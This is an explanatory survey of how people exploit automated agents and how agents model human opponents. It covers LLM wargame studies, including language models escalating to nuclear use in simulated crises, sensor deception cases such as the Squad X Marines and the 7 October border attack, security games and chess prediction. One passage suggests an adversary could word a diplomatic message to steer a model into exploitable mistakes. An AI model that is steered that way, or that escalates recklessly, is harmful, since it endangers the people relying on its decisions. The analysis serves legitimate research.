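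ChatGPT's moves put pressure on the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coastguard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic crude exports and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others wanted to hold back to avoid losing the public argument. They also debated how to answer Russia's invented legal claim to the area.

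The players noticed that ChatGPT seemed to increase the pressure in small steps whatever NATO did, and its behaviour sometimes appeared predetermined. Wolfe attributes this partly to the weights, which changed too little to produce different behaviour. The penalty for escalation also encouraged caution. Experts on Russia thought its real leadership would be more volatile and would sometimes respond with sudden, disproportionate threats.

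Wolfe suggests larger changes triggered by particular events, such as making the simulated Russia much more willing to take risks after a humiliation. This might be more realistic, but it could also give players a new way to manipulate the simulated Russia. Players who knew the trigger could humiliate Russia on purpose to provoke a reckless move. A trigger that made Russia back down when NATO committed enough forces would be even easier to exploit.

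ChatGPT also made factual mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. An informed opponent could exploit these mistakes with little need to predict ChatGPT's next move.

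The attachés and four outside experts judged whether ChatGPT behaved plausibly, not which side won. The attachés played only once, so they could not use what they had learned about its steady escalation in a second game. The game is evidence that experienced people can quickly notice a language model's habits, but it did not test how much they could gain from knowing them.

### Comparing language models with human players

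Most other studies compare decisions that people and models make separately. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 48 teams totalling 214 national security experts. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the team set rules for using force, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then accidentally caused Chinese casualties, and in the second move the team planned a response to China, which either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

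Lamparth and colleagues gave the same scenario to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One model simulated a whole team's discussion, and the researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as the experts did, and how likely a team was to take aggressive action in the second move, depending on its first move.

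| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The models behaved broadly like the experts but differed on particular actions. In the first move, for example, all three were more likely than the experts to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". The models also became aggressive after a peaceful start more often than the experts, although the experts' rate of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more actions than the two newer models did, so a more capable model was not necessarily a better substitute for a person.

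The models represented differences between people poorly. Lamparth and colleagues described some simulated teams as all strict pacifists and others as all aggressive sociopaths, but this made no statistically significant difference to any model's choice of actions. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss the problem until they reached agreement. A player who trained against such teams might learn what the model usually does but would get little practice at adjusting to different commanders.

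Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models in four crisis simulations and compared their choices with those of students, not experts. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and by the second round the models did little or no better than that.

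The study's design may explain part of this drop. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices, but the prompt asked the models for both rounds in one answer, so the models apparently made their second choices without those results. The low agreement does not show that the models chose badly, since the students' decisions were not necessarily the best ones.

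The models' explanations for their choices mostly cited stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom discussed how to defeat or weaken an adversary. This might make the models poor substitutes for an aggressive opponent, but their stated reasons may not reliably predict their actions. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### Broad habits and unstable decisions

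Studies in which language models play each other have found much more extreme escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models lead opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the 21 match-ups. ChatGPT, by contrast, made no direct nuclear threat when it played Russia, but its prompt penalised escalation. The scenario and the instructions can therefore affect escalation as much as the use of a language model does.

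Individual models may still have recognisable styles. Payne's paper describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if both betray. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile environments, which proved disastrous for them. An opponent who knew which model they faced could use these tendencies without knowing anything about the model's network.

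A person may be able to predict a language model's general tendency but not what it will do on a given turn. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews research in which models changed their decisions in a crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. It also describes wargames between invented countries in which most models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern.

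Unlike the randomness of a good mixed strategy, a language model's unpredictability may come from wording that has no bearing on the game, and it could lead to a bad move as easily as a good one. An opponent who can influence the prompt, for example through a diplomatic message, might find wording that makes the model more likely to make a mistake they can exploit.

Colonel Blotto, a simple allocation game, gives a more direct measure of strategic skill. Players secretly divide their troops among several states, and whoever sends more troops to a state wins it. The best allocation depends on what opponents are likely to do. Suppose each player has 90 troops for nine states, and whoever takes the most states wins. A player who sends 10 troops to each state loses to one who sends 17 to each of five states and divides the other five troops among the remaining four. That player loses to someone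 who sends three troops to each of the four weak states and the other 78 to one strong state.

In *Not Yet* (2026), people did better than language models in a Blotto tournament, even when it included equal numbers of human and machine strategies. The most successful people concentrated on five states but still sent some troops to four weaker ones. The models' allocations were usually legal and plausible but less well suited to what the other players were doing. Players submitted their strategies without learning any particular opponent's rules, so the result concerns general judgment about opponents rather than the ability to exploit a known agent.

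Language models have also performed poorly against other software. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested one as a wargame player against demonstration agents in 16 scenarios. It won about 63 per cent of its games against the blue agent but only 19 per cent against the red one. The difference suggests that the scenarios favoured one side, so the average of about 41 per cent is a poor measure of the model's ability to find an opponent's weaknesses.

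## Field trials and combat cases involving automated sensors

A chess program receives the exact position of every piece, and Falco received exact data about the aircraft it was fighting. Equipment in the field has to work out from camera images, heat or radar whether an enemy is there. An opponent can therefore defeat it before it applies any rule about how to respond, either by looking like something else or by destroying the sensor.

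Armed forces keep most of their test results secret, so the public evidence is mainly officials' anecdotes, videos and inquiries into failures. The cases below involve a learned detector, a border system that soldiers operated by remote control, and missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image. None is a complete rule-based agent, but a rule such as "if a person approaches, raise the alarm" is no more reliable than the sensor that triggers it.

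### Eight Marines and a person detector

Squad X was a DARPA programme to give infantry squads robots, drones and sensors that could warn them of an enemy. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes how a group of Marines fooled one of its prototypes. His source was Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story of a test in which Marines tried to evade a system trained to recognise people. They spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked. The system did not detect any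 of the eight Marines.

According to Scharre, the detector was trained on examples of people walking. Such a detector relies on whatever features separated people from the background in its training data. If everyone in the data is upright and walking, an upright shape and a regular stride are useful features, and training does not penalize relying on them. A somersaulting Marine has neither feature. Researchers call this problem distributional shift, meaning that a system receives data unlike the data it was trained on. KataGo's trouble with rings may have a similar cause.

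A human guard who had never seen a Marine in a cardboard box would still wonder why a box was crossing the road, because the guard knows that boxes don't move by themselves. A detector trained only to recognise people lacks that knowledge.

The Marines had not read the detector's code, but they had acted out its training examples for six days, so they had a good basis for guessing what it would miss. This is closest to knowing the principles behind an agent, one of the three ways of knowing a design described earlier. It isn't clear how much this knowledge helped, because there was no comparison group of Marines who had not taken part in the training. Soldiers who knew only that the robot was built to detect people might also have thought of hiding in a box.

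The story is an anecdote from one official, and DARPA has not published data from the game. The most important missing figure is how often the detector missed Marines who walked up to it without a disguise. If it often missed them too, the disguises may have made little difference. Four of the eight successful Marines also worked in pairs, so if each pair counts as one attempt, there were only six attempts. A detector that caught 40 per cent of such approaches would miss all six about one time in 20.

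A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider in 2023 that the game appeared to be an early prototype test. The spokesperson said that the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations" in a far more challenging environment in the next experiment, but gave no figures. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do by 2023.

Other tests in the programme used several kinds of evidence at once. Stone's *Knock, knock. Who's there?* describes a week of trials with Marines in California in early 2019. The robots had learned to recognise doors and windows so that they could quickly find people coming out of them. They showed the operator any motion they detected, a still image and any weapon they saw, so the operator could judge the threat from all three. A camera system may not recognise a person hidden in a box, but if it also reports unexplained movement,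 the operator has a chance to notice the person.

In another experiment, AI on drones tried to identify Marines wearing different camouflage uniforms in different surroundings. Root told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that some uniforms worked well. He was more interested in the data, which developers could use to train later systems. A disguise that works in a trial may therefore become a training example, as the cyclic attack did for KataGo.

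### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies broke through the barrier between the Gaza Strip and Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had upgraded the barrier two years earlier with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely controlled machine guns. Many commentators described the attack as a defeat for automated defence because the barrier collapsed so quickly.

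The guns needed a human operator, although some press reports called them automated. PBS's *Failure at the Fence* explains that sensors alerted soldiers to an intruder, and a soldier could then fire by remote control. Rotem Horowitz, who had watched the camera feeds for two years, said that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they acted. They often fired warning shots near people who approached the fence. An attacker therefore faced a chain of sensors, communications links and soldiers.

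Hamas had studied this chain closely, in ways that required no knowledge of the system's software. Documents recovered after the attack listed the positions of surveillance systems, and fighters carried satellite images marked with key structures along the barrier. The guns were in plain view, and Avner Barnea, a former officer in Israel's security service, told Globes that everyone knew where they were. According to Ynetnews, Hamas also built a model of the Israeli base at Nahal Oz to practise capturing it.

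The Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 began with a barrage of rockets. Small drones dropped explosives on towers along the Gaza barrier while snipers shot at cameras. *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023* (Page, 2025) finds that drones took part in four of the five attacks on Israeli defence posts that Hamas filmed. Some towers lost their sensors and remote guns, and damage to communications made it harder to pass on warnings. PBS verified drone attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell from the videos how badly the towers were damaged.

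Dany Tirza, who once headed the military's fence administration, told PBS that command of the whole area depended on one control system, which the attackers cut. Helicopters arrived but could not fire, because their crews relied on someone on the ground to tell them which forces were which. Like Van Riper's use of couriers in Millennium Challenge, the attack exploited the opponent's dependence on communications.

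The sensors had still detected the attackers. At Nahal Oz, each soldier on watch saw between two and five breaches in her section of the fence, according to the BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas*, which draws on survivors' accounts and military briefings to bereaved families. The soldiers reported armed people running towards the fence, and an officer tried to shoot at them remotely. Then the screens began to go dark as gunmen hit the cameras. Video from a tower near Kissufim shows the tower's gun firing on a group of fighters. Israel Defense reports that soldiers kept using the remaining cameras and guns after attackers had entered some bases.

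The Marines in the Squad X game went unnoticed, whereas the observers at the border could see the attack but had too little to stop it with. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* summarises the inquiries that the military published in February 2025. The military's southern command had planned for a worst case of about 70 infiltrators at two places, but about 5,000 came. JNS reports a military count of 114 breaches in the fence. The system might not have coped with an attack of that size even if every gun had kept working.

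Israel spent most of the barrier's budget underground, to stop tunnels. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher quoted by Globes, said that planners designed the fence around a scenario in which attackers climbed over it with a ladder. Like the guard who did not know about gate C, they did not expect attackers to fly over it or break through with heavy machinery. The military's inquiry found that the defences had pushed Hamas to look for a way in that did not use tunnels, just as closing off the passing-rule exploit in KataGo led attackers to another exploit.

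Staffing and maintenance also contributed to the collapse. Fewer than 700 soldiers were on the border, according to All Israel News. Many of those at Nahal Oz were unarmed, and three of the seven observation balloons along the border were out of service. The inquiry found that confidence in the barrier had led the military to station fewer troops there, so a sensor failure mattered more than it would have with a larger force.

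An organisation can also know its opponent's plan and still fail to prepare a best response, as Israel did. More than a year before the attack, Israel obtained a Hamas document of about 40 pages, code-named "Jericho Wall". According to the New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire, the plan included using drones to knock out cameras and machine guns at the border. Officials thought it was too difficult for Hamas to carry out. The chief of staff did not hear of the document until two weeks after the war began, according to Zitun.

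A committee of experts led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, later reviewed the military's investigations. According to Israel National News, the six main causes the committee found include misunderstanding the threat, failing to deal with the Jericho Wall plan and making poor decisions the night before, but not the failure of sensors or guns. The committee concluded that the military had enough good information to raise the alarm, and that observers had noticed signs of enemy activity well before the war.

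The attack on the sensors probably made the defenders slower and more confused, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the troop shortage and the failure to prepare. The attack is poor evidence that people can outwit automated agents, because Hamas did not exploit any decision made by a machine.

The clearest example of a predictable rule was one that soldiers followed. Infantry at Nahal Oz drove along the fence before dawn every day. That morning their superiors told them to delay the patrol and stay back because of a possible threat from anti-tank missiles. Israel Ziv, a former head of the military's operations division, told the BBC that holding troops back like this was standard procedure, and that Hamas knew this and exploited it. If Ziv's judgment is right, an attacker could trigger the order on purpose, just as an opponent could trigger the scripted fighter's flare.

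### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres covering the wings and part of the body of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. Tyres soon appeared on other types of aircraft. The most widely discussed explanation is that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that identify targets from images.

Ukraine had received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which use an infrared camera to find the target in the last stage of flight. According to Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, the missile tries to match the camera's thermal image with a reference model of its target. This method needs no radio signal, so jamming doesn't affect it, but it depends on the target looking roughly as expected.

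A simple version of such a matching program would calculate a similarity score for each object and accept any object above a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncovered bomber scores 0.9, the outline of a bomber painted on the ground scores 0.7, and a bomber covered with tyres scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the program finds only the uncovered bomber. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 lets it find the one with tyres, but any threshold low enough to do that also accepts the painted outline, which scores higher. To accept the covered bomber and reject the outline, the developers would have to change how the program measures similarity or add another sensor.

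The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Russia painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels. Its headline says that the US military had confirmed the purpose of the tyres. The article relies on remarks by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion in September 2024. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft as a plane when tyres cover its wings. In the quoted remarks, she did not say that she knew Russia's reasons or that the tyres had made any missile miss.

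Circumstantial evidence supports the explanation. The War Zone had pointed out earlier that crude Ukrainian drones attacked Engels repeatedly before anyone saw tyres there. If the tyres were simply padding against drones, Russia would have had reason to add them sooner. Russia had also repainted warships in the Black Sea around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, apparently to break up their outlines.

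Some observers nevertheless thought the tyres were a physical shield. Aussiedlerbote reported that a NATO official had told CNN the alliance suspected "drone defense", and it was uncertain whether the tyres had any effect. A crew might hope that the tyres would both hide the aircraft's shape and absorb some fragments.

Nobody has publicly identified a missile or drone that failed because of the tyres. Russia was still using them in October 2024, when DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 on each wing of the bombers at the Arctic base at Olenya. More than a year of use suggests that Russian commanders thought the tyres were worthwhile, although old tyres are so cheap that even a small chance of success would have justified them.

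Moore was mainly concerned about how quickly the people using a recognition model could update it. A user who sees tyres on the enemy's aircraft could label new photographs and retrain the model to recognise the covered aircraft. If that takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The model does not change between updates, so the side that can change faster has the advantage. A military developer may have to wait for photographs of the new disguise, whereas KataGo's developer could generate new training examples on a computer.

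### Decoys and defences that hold up

Simple tricks may work less well as recognition improves. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 was no longer enough to fool an enemy. He expected an enemy's algorithms to discount a crude decoy immediately, according to The War Zone. A convincing decoy would have to reproduce the aircraft's signature (its heat, radar reflections and other traces) and the pattern of activity around it. Allvin was stating an expectation, not a test result, but he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of a method his own service wanted to use.

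A system that requires several sensors to agree is harder to fool with decoys, but it also misses more real targets. If a decoy has an even chance of fooling each of three independent sensors, it has only a one-in-eight chance of fooling all three. If each sensor recognises a real aircraft 90 per cent of the time, all three will do so only 73 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement therefore makes disguises like the tyres more effective, since an aircraft only has to hide from one sensor.

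In an excerpt from his book, *Hyperwar* (2023), Scharre expects AI to make it increasingly difficult for forces to hide, despite the result of the Marines' game, because it can process so much information at once. He thinks this will make camouflage and decoys more valuable. An army that can no longer avoid being seen has more reason to mislead the enemy about what it is seeing.

Squad X also produced BEAM, a system that does not use machine learning. It is a network of radios, built by the company CACI, that detects and locates enemy signals and can jam them. Root told AFCEA that BEAM was technically not AI, although it changed its behaviour according to the threats it found and the stage of the mission. This makes it the closest thing in the programme to a rule-based agent. US forces used it in Afghanistan and Iraq, where Root reported "great effects" but said he could not give details,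 so it is unclear whether any opponent tried to deceive it.

Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, has a longer public record. Eviatar Matania, a professor of security studies, told Globes that it had been so successful against rockets from Gaza that the government no longer had to respond at once to every attack. Hamas knew about the system for more than a decade, but for most of that time this knowledge did not give it a reliable way to get rockets through.

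Hamas and its allies opened their 7 October attack with about 2,500 rockets in roughly 20 minutes, according to Page, who thinks they were probably trying to overwhelm Iron Dome. Page judges that Israel's air defences and counter-drone equipment were largely ineffective that day. Such a barrage does not depend on predicting how the software will choose its targets, because a defence can identify every rocket correctly and still run out of interceptors. Eran Ortal, an Israeli brigadier general, had warned in 2018 that the enemy was studying Iron Dome and developing ways to challenge it, and that its operating cost made long periods of fighting difficult to sustain.

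## What it takes to model a human opponent

An agent that could predict its human opponent would be harder to trick. The scripted fighter that brakes whenever someone closes from behind could ignore a fast pass if it could infer that the pilot didn't plan to shoot. This requires an opponent model, an estimate of how the opponent chooses actions. A StarCraft program that infers a rush from two early barracks has a very simple opponent model, which doesn't account for players who let the scout see the barracks to mislead the program.

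A fuller model has to specify which actions the person considers, what the person wants and believes, how reliably the person picks the better option, and how all of this changes with experience. Not every agent needs such a model. In the game with two gates, a guard who covers gate A with probability 3/4 concedes 0.75 a day on average, whatever the attacker wants or believes. A model is useful if the guard hopes to concede less than 0.75, or if the game has no such guarantee, as with more than two players.

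### How far ahead people think

People often depart from what game theory recommends, but in regular ways. In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players are rational and know that the others are too, they all choose 0. In practice, first guesses cluster near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

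Level-k models explain this by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and their guesses average about 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. If the average is 37, the winning number is about 25, so the level-2 player does well and the player who chooses the "rational" 0 loses.

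Reasoning further can leave a guard worse off. Suppose a level-0 guard covers each gate half the time. A level-1 attacker then goes to A, a level-2 guard covers A, a level-3 attacker goes to B, and a level-4 guard covers B. A level-4 guard facing a level-1 attacker therefore leaves A open and loses 3. To use this model, the guard has to estimate how far this particular attacker reasons and then go exactly one step further.

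Quantal response is a model of mistakes. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If U(A) and U(B) are the gains that a person expects from two options, the chance of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [U(A) − U(B)]))

The number η measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, and as η grows their choices get closer to a best response.

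Suppose the guard covers A with probability 0.8. An attack on A then gains 0.6 on average and an attack on B gains 0.8, so an attacker who made no mistakes would always choose B. With η = 2, the attacker chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 40 per cent, and gains 0.72 on average. The guard therefore concedes slightly less than the 0.75 it would concede under the optimal policy, but it would concede 0.8 to an attacker who made no mistakes.

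Zhu, Peterson and colleagues tested these ideas on 4,900 people, who made 93,460 choices in 2,416 games (*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, 2024). In each game, two players had two options each, and nobody learned the result before starting the next game. The researchers scored each theory's predictions on a scale from 0 per cent, for random guessing, to 100 per cent, for a neural network trained on the same kind of data. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes a best response to the other, scored 24 per cent. A level-1 model with quantal response and some risk aversion scored 82 per cent.

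The score rose to 97 per cent when Zhu and colleagues let the depth of reasoning and the amount of error vary from game to game. People's choices followed the payoffs less closely in complicated games. This affected how well they picked their own best option more than how well they guessed what the other player would do. An agent programmed with a fixed human error rate will therefore overestimate how well people play complicated games and underestimate how well they play simple ones.

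These scores measure how well a theory predicts the share of people who choose each option, but an agent in a contest faces one person. The main experiment included only types of game with at least one stable pair of fixed choices. The gate game has no such pair, because whichever gates the two sides pick, one side would do better by switching. The best data on these models therefore do not cover contests of hiding and guessing. They also do not cover learning, because the players received no feedback.

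### Airport patrols and human attackers

Security planners have used game theory against real opponents. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used the ARMOR program to decide when to run checkpoints on the approach roads and where to send dog patrols. ARMOR computes a mixed strategy from estimates of the losses and gains from an attack on each target, then draws a schedule at random. It is neither a script nor a learned agent, and its probabilities stay the same until someone recomputes them.

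The underlying model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other observes it before responding. An attacker, for example, can watch the airport for weeks before picking a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a class of games that includes ARMOR's, a defender's best policy when the attacker is watching is also an equilibrium policy when the attacker has seen nothing. The police, like the guard in the gate game, therefore don't need to know whether anyone is watching in order to choose a policy.

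ARMOR and similar systems assumed that attackers were perfectly rational, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. Attacks on airports are too rare to test this assumption with real cases, so researchers have run experiments in which people play the attacker.

In a set of experiments from 2009, the attackers saw only a limited number of the defender's choices. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* reports that the best defence allowed for anchoring, a tendency to start from a simple assumption (here, that the defender is equally likely to protect every target) and adjust too little.

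The gate game shows roughly how much this could help the guard. Suppose the guard covers A on 95 per cent of days, but the attacker estimates 72.5 per cent, halfway between the truth and an even split. The attacker then expects to gain 0.825 at A and 0.725 at B, so goes to A and actually gains 0.15. A guard who ignored the bias would concede 0.75. But an attacker who watched for longer would notice that the guard was almost never at B, go there and gain 0.95.

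Yang and colleagues used a web-based game to compare defences, some based on quantal response and others on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. These models fitted the players' choices better than perfect rationality did, and the quantal-response defence did better than the previous leading method against imperfect attackers. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies quantal response to defenders, since the people who allocate guards also make mistakes.

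A planner can try to limit the damage from any mistake the attacker makes, instead of modelling those mistakes. Pita, John and colleagues proposed this in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. Their approach did well against the early quantal-response models, but later experiments favoured a version of quantal response in which people give their own weights to the reward, the penalty and the chance of being caught. The comparison therefore depends on how good the model is and on who plays, because someone in a web game has less time and less reason to study the defence than a real attacker.

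### Predicting people's chess moves

Chess provides far more data on human choices than security does. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained on games from the website Lichess. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band to predict the move a person had made, even if it was bad.

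The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the person played. The Maia networks scored between 46 and 52.9 per cent, depending on how close the player's rating was to the ratings of the players in the training games. Stockfish, then a conventional search-based chess engine, scored 33 to 41 per cent. Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, scored at most 46 per cent.

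Weakening a chess engine did not make it play more like a human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish's search to various depths, as chess sites do to give amateurs a chance, and found that the stronger versions better predicted the moves of players at almost every level. Adding a search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. An engine that predicts a person's move by working out the move it would make itself, like the alpha-beta programs described earlier, is therefore using a poor model of the person.

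McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that reduce the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. An agent could use such predictions to steer a person into positions where people often blunder, much as a person playing anti-computer chess steers the machine into positions it plays badly.

Prediction has improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted the human player's move in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 test positions. Maia-2 predicted 52 per cent on the same positions, and the best earlier system, which used search, predicted 55.9 per cent. The test excluded the first moves of each game and any position after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds.

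Those exclusions matter because people play differently in a hurry. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also receives clock information. It was 1.34 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 on the full test set, and 4.92 points more accurate when players were nearly out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed most of the 4.92-point advantage, so the model was using that information.

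Stronger players tend to be easier to predict. In a test reported in *Matilda* (2026), Maia-3 predicted 52 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61 per cent by those rated 2500 to 2800, but only 58 per cent by those above 2800. Good players agree more often because they find the same good moves. An agent can so predict an expert relatively well but gain little from it, because the expert's predictable moves are mostly sound.

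Modelling individual players has helped little. People do have personal styles, since a program in earlier work cited by Monroe and colleagues could recognise players from just a few of their games. But *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training on particular players' games raised Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent.

An accuracy of 57 per cent in predicting human moves may be close to the limit in many positions, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves. That accuracy is enough for a trap that depends on one likely reply. But if each prediction were independent, the program would predict five moves in a row correctly only about 6 per cent of the time, so a long plan that relied on a particular sequence of human errors would usually fail.

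### Planning around human habits in Diplomacy

Human-regularised planning combines imitation with calculation, because a program that only imitates people also copies their mistakes, and one that only calculates may misjudge what people will do. The planner looks for valuable actions, with a penalty for straying from what people usually choose. Monroe and colleagues note that a 2022 method for adapting tree search in this way made Maia slightly better at predicting human chess moves, whereas ordinary search had made it worse.

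If H(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and V(a) is the value that the planner estimates for it, the planner chooses each action with a probability proportional to

H(a) × e^(V(a)/λ)

The number λ sets how closely the planner keeps to human habits. Suppose people choose between a familiar move worth 1 and an unusual move worth 2, and pick the familiar one 90 per cent of the time. The planner picks the unusual move 23 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 94 per cent of the time with λ = 0.2. If people chose both moves equally often, the formula would reduce to quantal response, with η equal to 1/λ.

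Researchers at Meta developed this approach for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players write their orders secretly and reveal them simultaneously, so each needs to predict the others. The minimax guarantee does not apply with seven players. A program that learns only by playing itself may also pick up conventions that people don't share. Meta found signs of this when an agent trained without human games played in a way that was incompatible with agents whose training had started from human data.

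Diplodocus, which Meta presented in 2022, combined learning and planning with a model of human play. Two variants of the agent finished first and third in the ratings of a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, played in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Cicero, from the same year, played Diplomacy with negotiation in written messages. It scored more than twice the human players' average over 40 games in an anonymous online league.

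Both agents combined learning with search, and neither retrained itself during a game. Their results are good evidence that an agent with a model of people can compete with people in a game of alliances. We can't tell from these results how well the agents would have resisted opponents who had studied them, because the players in Cicero's league did not know they were facing a program.

### Language models as substitutes for people

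Language models are trained on so much human writing that designers might use them as ready-made models of human opponents. The wargame studies described earlier gave mixed results, but simpler games allow a closer comparison. Teo cites a 2025 study in which leading language models guessed around 18 in the beauty contest, about half the typical human guess. An agent that used the models' guesses to predict human guesses would choose 12, two-thirds of 18, when the winning number was about 25.

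Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives 20 more. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each request therefore roughly indicates how deeply the player reasoned. Almost none of the LLM-based methods the researchers tried reproduced the spread of human requests.

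Teo studied how play changes over time, using Qwen 2.5 models in a four-player, ten-round game. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose. Making their output more random widened the range of their choices but did not reproduce the mix of shallow and deep reasoners found in human groups.

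Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of models with at most 32 billion parameters. These models kept cooperating in the last round, but in a larger comparison that Teo cites, many other models stopped. The finding about learning may therefore not apply to language models in general.

Language models can still be good at finding patterns in an opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Some were rule-based and, 90 per cent of the time, followed a rule such as playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. The people knew that the program's strategy was fixed but not what it was.

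This study is one of the few to directly measure how well people learn an agent's rules by playing against it. People won well above chance against the simpler fixed programs but did no better than chance against the three most complex. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 found the patterns sooner and could exploit two programs that people could not, though neither beat the most complex one. When people found a pattern, they eventually won about as often as the models.

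Wang and colleagues then searched for short computer programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 also tracked which move tended to follow which. These programs may not match what goes on inside a person or a model, but they predicted behaviour better than a standard theory from economics. The program for people predicted the language models less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people less well than the program for people did. A language model may therefore be a capable opponent but a poor guide to what a person would do.

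### When a person fakes a habit

Some of the programs in the rock-paper-scissors experiment modeled their opponents. They looked for patterns in the other player's moves, predicted the next one and always played the move that would beat it. An opponent who could work out the prediction would win every round. But people and language models mostly did worse against these programs than against the fixed ones, because they rarely reasoned about what the program was predicting. They had neither the source code nor advisers, though, and a military opponent might have both.

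The guard faces the same risk. Suppose an attacker seems to go to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on the rest. Relying more on this habit reduces the guard's losses if the habit is real but increases them if it is not.

| Share of days guard covers A | Average loss if the habit is real | Average loss to an attacker who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
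| 90% | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

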